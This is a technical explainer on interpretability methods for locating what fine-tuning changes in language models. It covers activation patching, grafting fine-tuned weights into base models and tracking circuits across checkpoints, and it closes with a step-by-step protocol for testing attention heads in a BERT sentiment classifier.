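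A successful patch also doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the patched head. Suppose head A writes a number, a later head B copies it to the output, and fine-tuning changes only A, so that it writes 2 instead of 1. Patching B's output from the fine-tuned model into the original changes the result from 1 to 2, even though B's weights are the same in both.

| Moved from the fine-tuned model into the base model | Output |
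|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A's output | 2 |
| B's output | 2 |
| A's weights | 2 |
| B's weights | 1 |

Patching B's output transfers the whole improvement because that output contains the effect of the change in A. Finding where fine-tuning made the difference requires moving the weights between checkpoints. The fetching heads in Prakash and colleagues' experiment may similarly have passed on improvements from earlier heads.

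The same limitation applies to patching a whole layer. When Ciaperoni and colleagues put the original Qwen model's vectors into the harmful model at the third-to-last layer, the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose from 10.8% to 22.6%. The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. Patching an early layer didn't produce a significant recovery. The effects at the later layer are unlikely to come from a generic disturbance, since patching the placebo model there didn't raise its rate. But the vectors at a late layer contain everything the earlier layers have added, so the result shows that the difference is largely present by that layer, not which earlier weights produced it.

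In a BERT classifier, it is easier to put the base checkpoint's activations into the fine-tuned model than the reverse, because the fine-tuned model already has a trained classifier layer. If the prediction stays the same, the change in that activation wasn't necessary for it. If the prediction changes, the fine-tuned activation may have carried something important, or the later layers may no longer be able to use the old vectors. The second possibility is the biggest concern near the top of BERT, where vectors usually change most.

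### Grafting fine-tuned weights into the base model

Panigrahi and colleagues moved individual weights. With $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the base weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned ones and a mask $\gamma$ that is 1 for every weight to transfer and 0 for the rest, the grafted model is

$$\bar{\theta}(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

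A mask selected which fine-tuned weights to graft onto the pretrained model. It started with the weights that had moved most, and gradient descent then adjusted the selection to perform well on the task, without changing the weights' values. In RoBERTa-base, an encoder, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on most of 13 tasks. On SST-2, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned one 92.3%, and they gave the same label to 95.3% of the texts.

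Accuracy slightly overstates the result when the base model already gets many answers right by chance. On QNLI, which has two classes, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. The graft therefore reached 96% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy but 91% of its gain over a 50% baseline.

When the researchers transferred very few weights, choosing those that had moved most worked much worse than using the learned selection. Similarly, Li, Sen and colleagues found that large changes in decoders often occurred outside the layers that mattered most.

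Fine-tuning with a linear classifier layer on the classification token gave equally good grafts, which is encouraging for ordinary sentiment classifiers. The optimizer is a bigger obstacle. The main results used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a very common optimizer for fine-tuning BERT, small grafts performed poorly unless the researchers penalized the total movement of the weights during training. A classifier already trained with AdamW may therefore have no small graft that performs well.

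Learning the mask is also a form of training. It uses labelled examples to search a huge number of possible selections, so it may find a few thousand weight changes that can solve the task rather than the ones the fine-tuned model depended on. One control would be to learn a sentiment mask from the weight changes of a model fine-tuned on something else. If that mask worked nearly as well, the original mask's success would come mostly from the search.

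The grafted SST-2 model also differed from the original in its confidence. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, was 3.1%, compared with 7.4% for the original. Token attributions could therefore differ between the two models even where they predict the same label.

To compare checkpoints head by head without learning a mask, a researcher can copy one head's four matrices from the base checkpoint into the fine-tuned BERT, run the test set, and repeat this for all 144 heads. This tests the change to each head's weights, while ablation tests whether the model needs the head at all. With LoRA, the researcher first has to add the update to the frozen matrix and then extract the part that belongs to the head.

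### Following circuits over checkpoints

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that studies like that of Prakash and colleagues understate what fine-tuning changes, because they chose tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned decoders, mainly Pythia-1.4B with LoRA, on five kinds of arithmetic problem that the base models did poorly on. At the base checkpoint and ten later ones, they scored the connections between components with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points, and kept the top 5% as the circuit.

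Wang and colleagues counted how many nodes (components) or edges (connections) entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next. To get a rate of change, they divided each count by the number of nodes or edges in the first circuit and averaged the results. The rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes, and both kinds of change became rarer as accuracy improved. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between existing components.

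Some of this difference comes from how nodes and edges are counted. A node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If five of a node's ten edges are replaced, half of its original edges are gone but the node count hasn't changed. A fixed limit of 5% also means that whenever one edge enters the circuit, another has to leave, even if their scores barely differ. Comparing circuits from the same stage of two fine-tuning runs with different seeds would show how many of these changes a new seed can produce.

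There is some evidence that the edge changes carry useful information. When Wang and colleagues gave more LoRA capacity to the layers with the most edge changes, performance was on average 2.46% better than with standard LoRA of similar size.

The base circuits are hard to interpret, however. They reproduced the base model's behaviour well (77.5% faithfulness for addition and subtraction, over 80% for most other tasks), but that behaviour included many wrong answers. A circuit that produces wrong sums may not be an earlier form of the one that produces correct sums. The disagreement with Prakash and colleagues could come from the tasks, from counting edges instead of heads, or from both. In the film-review case, a linear classifier on the frozen base encoder at least shows how much of the task the base checkpoint can already do.

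### A protocol for the sentiment classifier

The following steps would test whether fine-tuning BERT-base on SST-2 made a particular attention head, or a word such as "superb", more important to the model's sentiment prediction.

1. **Write down the claim.** Name the output number, the expected direction of the change and the result that would count against it. If the head isn't known in advance, say how the data will select it.

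2. **Train several checkpoints.** Fine-tune from the same base checkpoint with 20 seeds and save the model after every epoch. Train 20 control models on the same reviews with an unrelated label, such as whether the review is longer than average. These controls do the same job as the placebo model of Ciaperoni and colleagues.

3. **Divide the texts.** Use one set of reviews to select heads and words and another to measure them. Don't select reviews by whether a checkpoint gets them right. Add edited pairs, such as the example review with "superb" and with "wooden".

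4. **Create the same output everywhere.** Freeze each encoder (base, fine-tuned and control) and train a linear sentiment classifier on it with identical settings. Train 20 of these on the base encoder to measure the effect of their seeds. Use the same pooling throughout and explain the "positive" logit minus the "negative" one. Repeat the measurement on the fine-tuned models with their own classifier layers.

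5. **Score the tokens in two ways.** Use integrated gradients with a mask baseline and also mask one token at a time. Check that the integrated gradients add up to the change in output. First try both methods on a copy of the model with a planted cue, and drop a method that can't find it. Report raw scores, shares and the output for the baseline.

6. **Ablate the heads.** Replace each head's output with its average over the same reviews at that checkpoint. Ablate promising heads in groups as well, because two heads that do the same job can hide each other's effect, and compare each group with random heads from the same layers. At the speed that Michel and colleagues measured, ablating every head in turn on 500 reviews takes less than seven hours for all 41 encoders.

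7. **Compare the change with the seeds and the controls.** The average change from base to fine-tuned should exceed what differences between seeds can explain. It should also be larger than the change from base to control.

8. **Move the weights.** Put the base weights of the selected heads back into the fine-tuned model, keep its own classifier layer, and measure the logit difference and accuracy. Do the same with random heads from the same layers. Then try the reverse graft into the base model, keeping in mind that its linear classifier may be unable to read the new vectors. For a claim about a word, run the edited pairs through both checkpoints.

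9. **Publish enough to repeat the test.** This includes the seeds, texts, settings, scores for every run and any step left out. Ciaperoni and colleagues do this in a sample report on their Qwen model, which lists as an open question when during fine-tuning the change began.

For a head, the results could support the following claims.

| Ablation score changes more than seeds explain | Control models show the same change | Restoring the head's base weights | Reasonable claim |
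|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Weakens the prediction more than restoring random heads | The change to this head's weights contributes to the sentiment decision |
| Yes | No | Has little effect | The model uses the head differently, probably because other parts changed |
| Yes | Yes | Either result | Training on these reviews changes the head's score even when the task isn't sentiment |
| No | No | Weakens the prediction more than restoring random heads | The weight change matters, but the ablation score missed it |
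| No | No | Has little effect | There is no evidence that fine-tuning changed the head's role |

Before concluding that restoring a head has little effect, the researcher should also restore it together with other promising heads.
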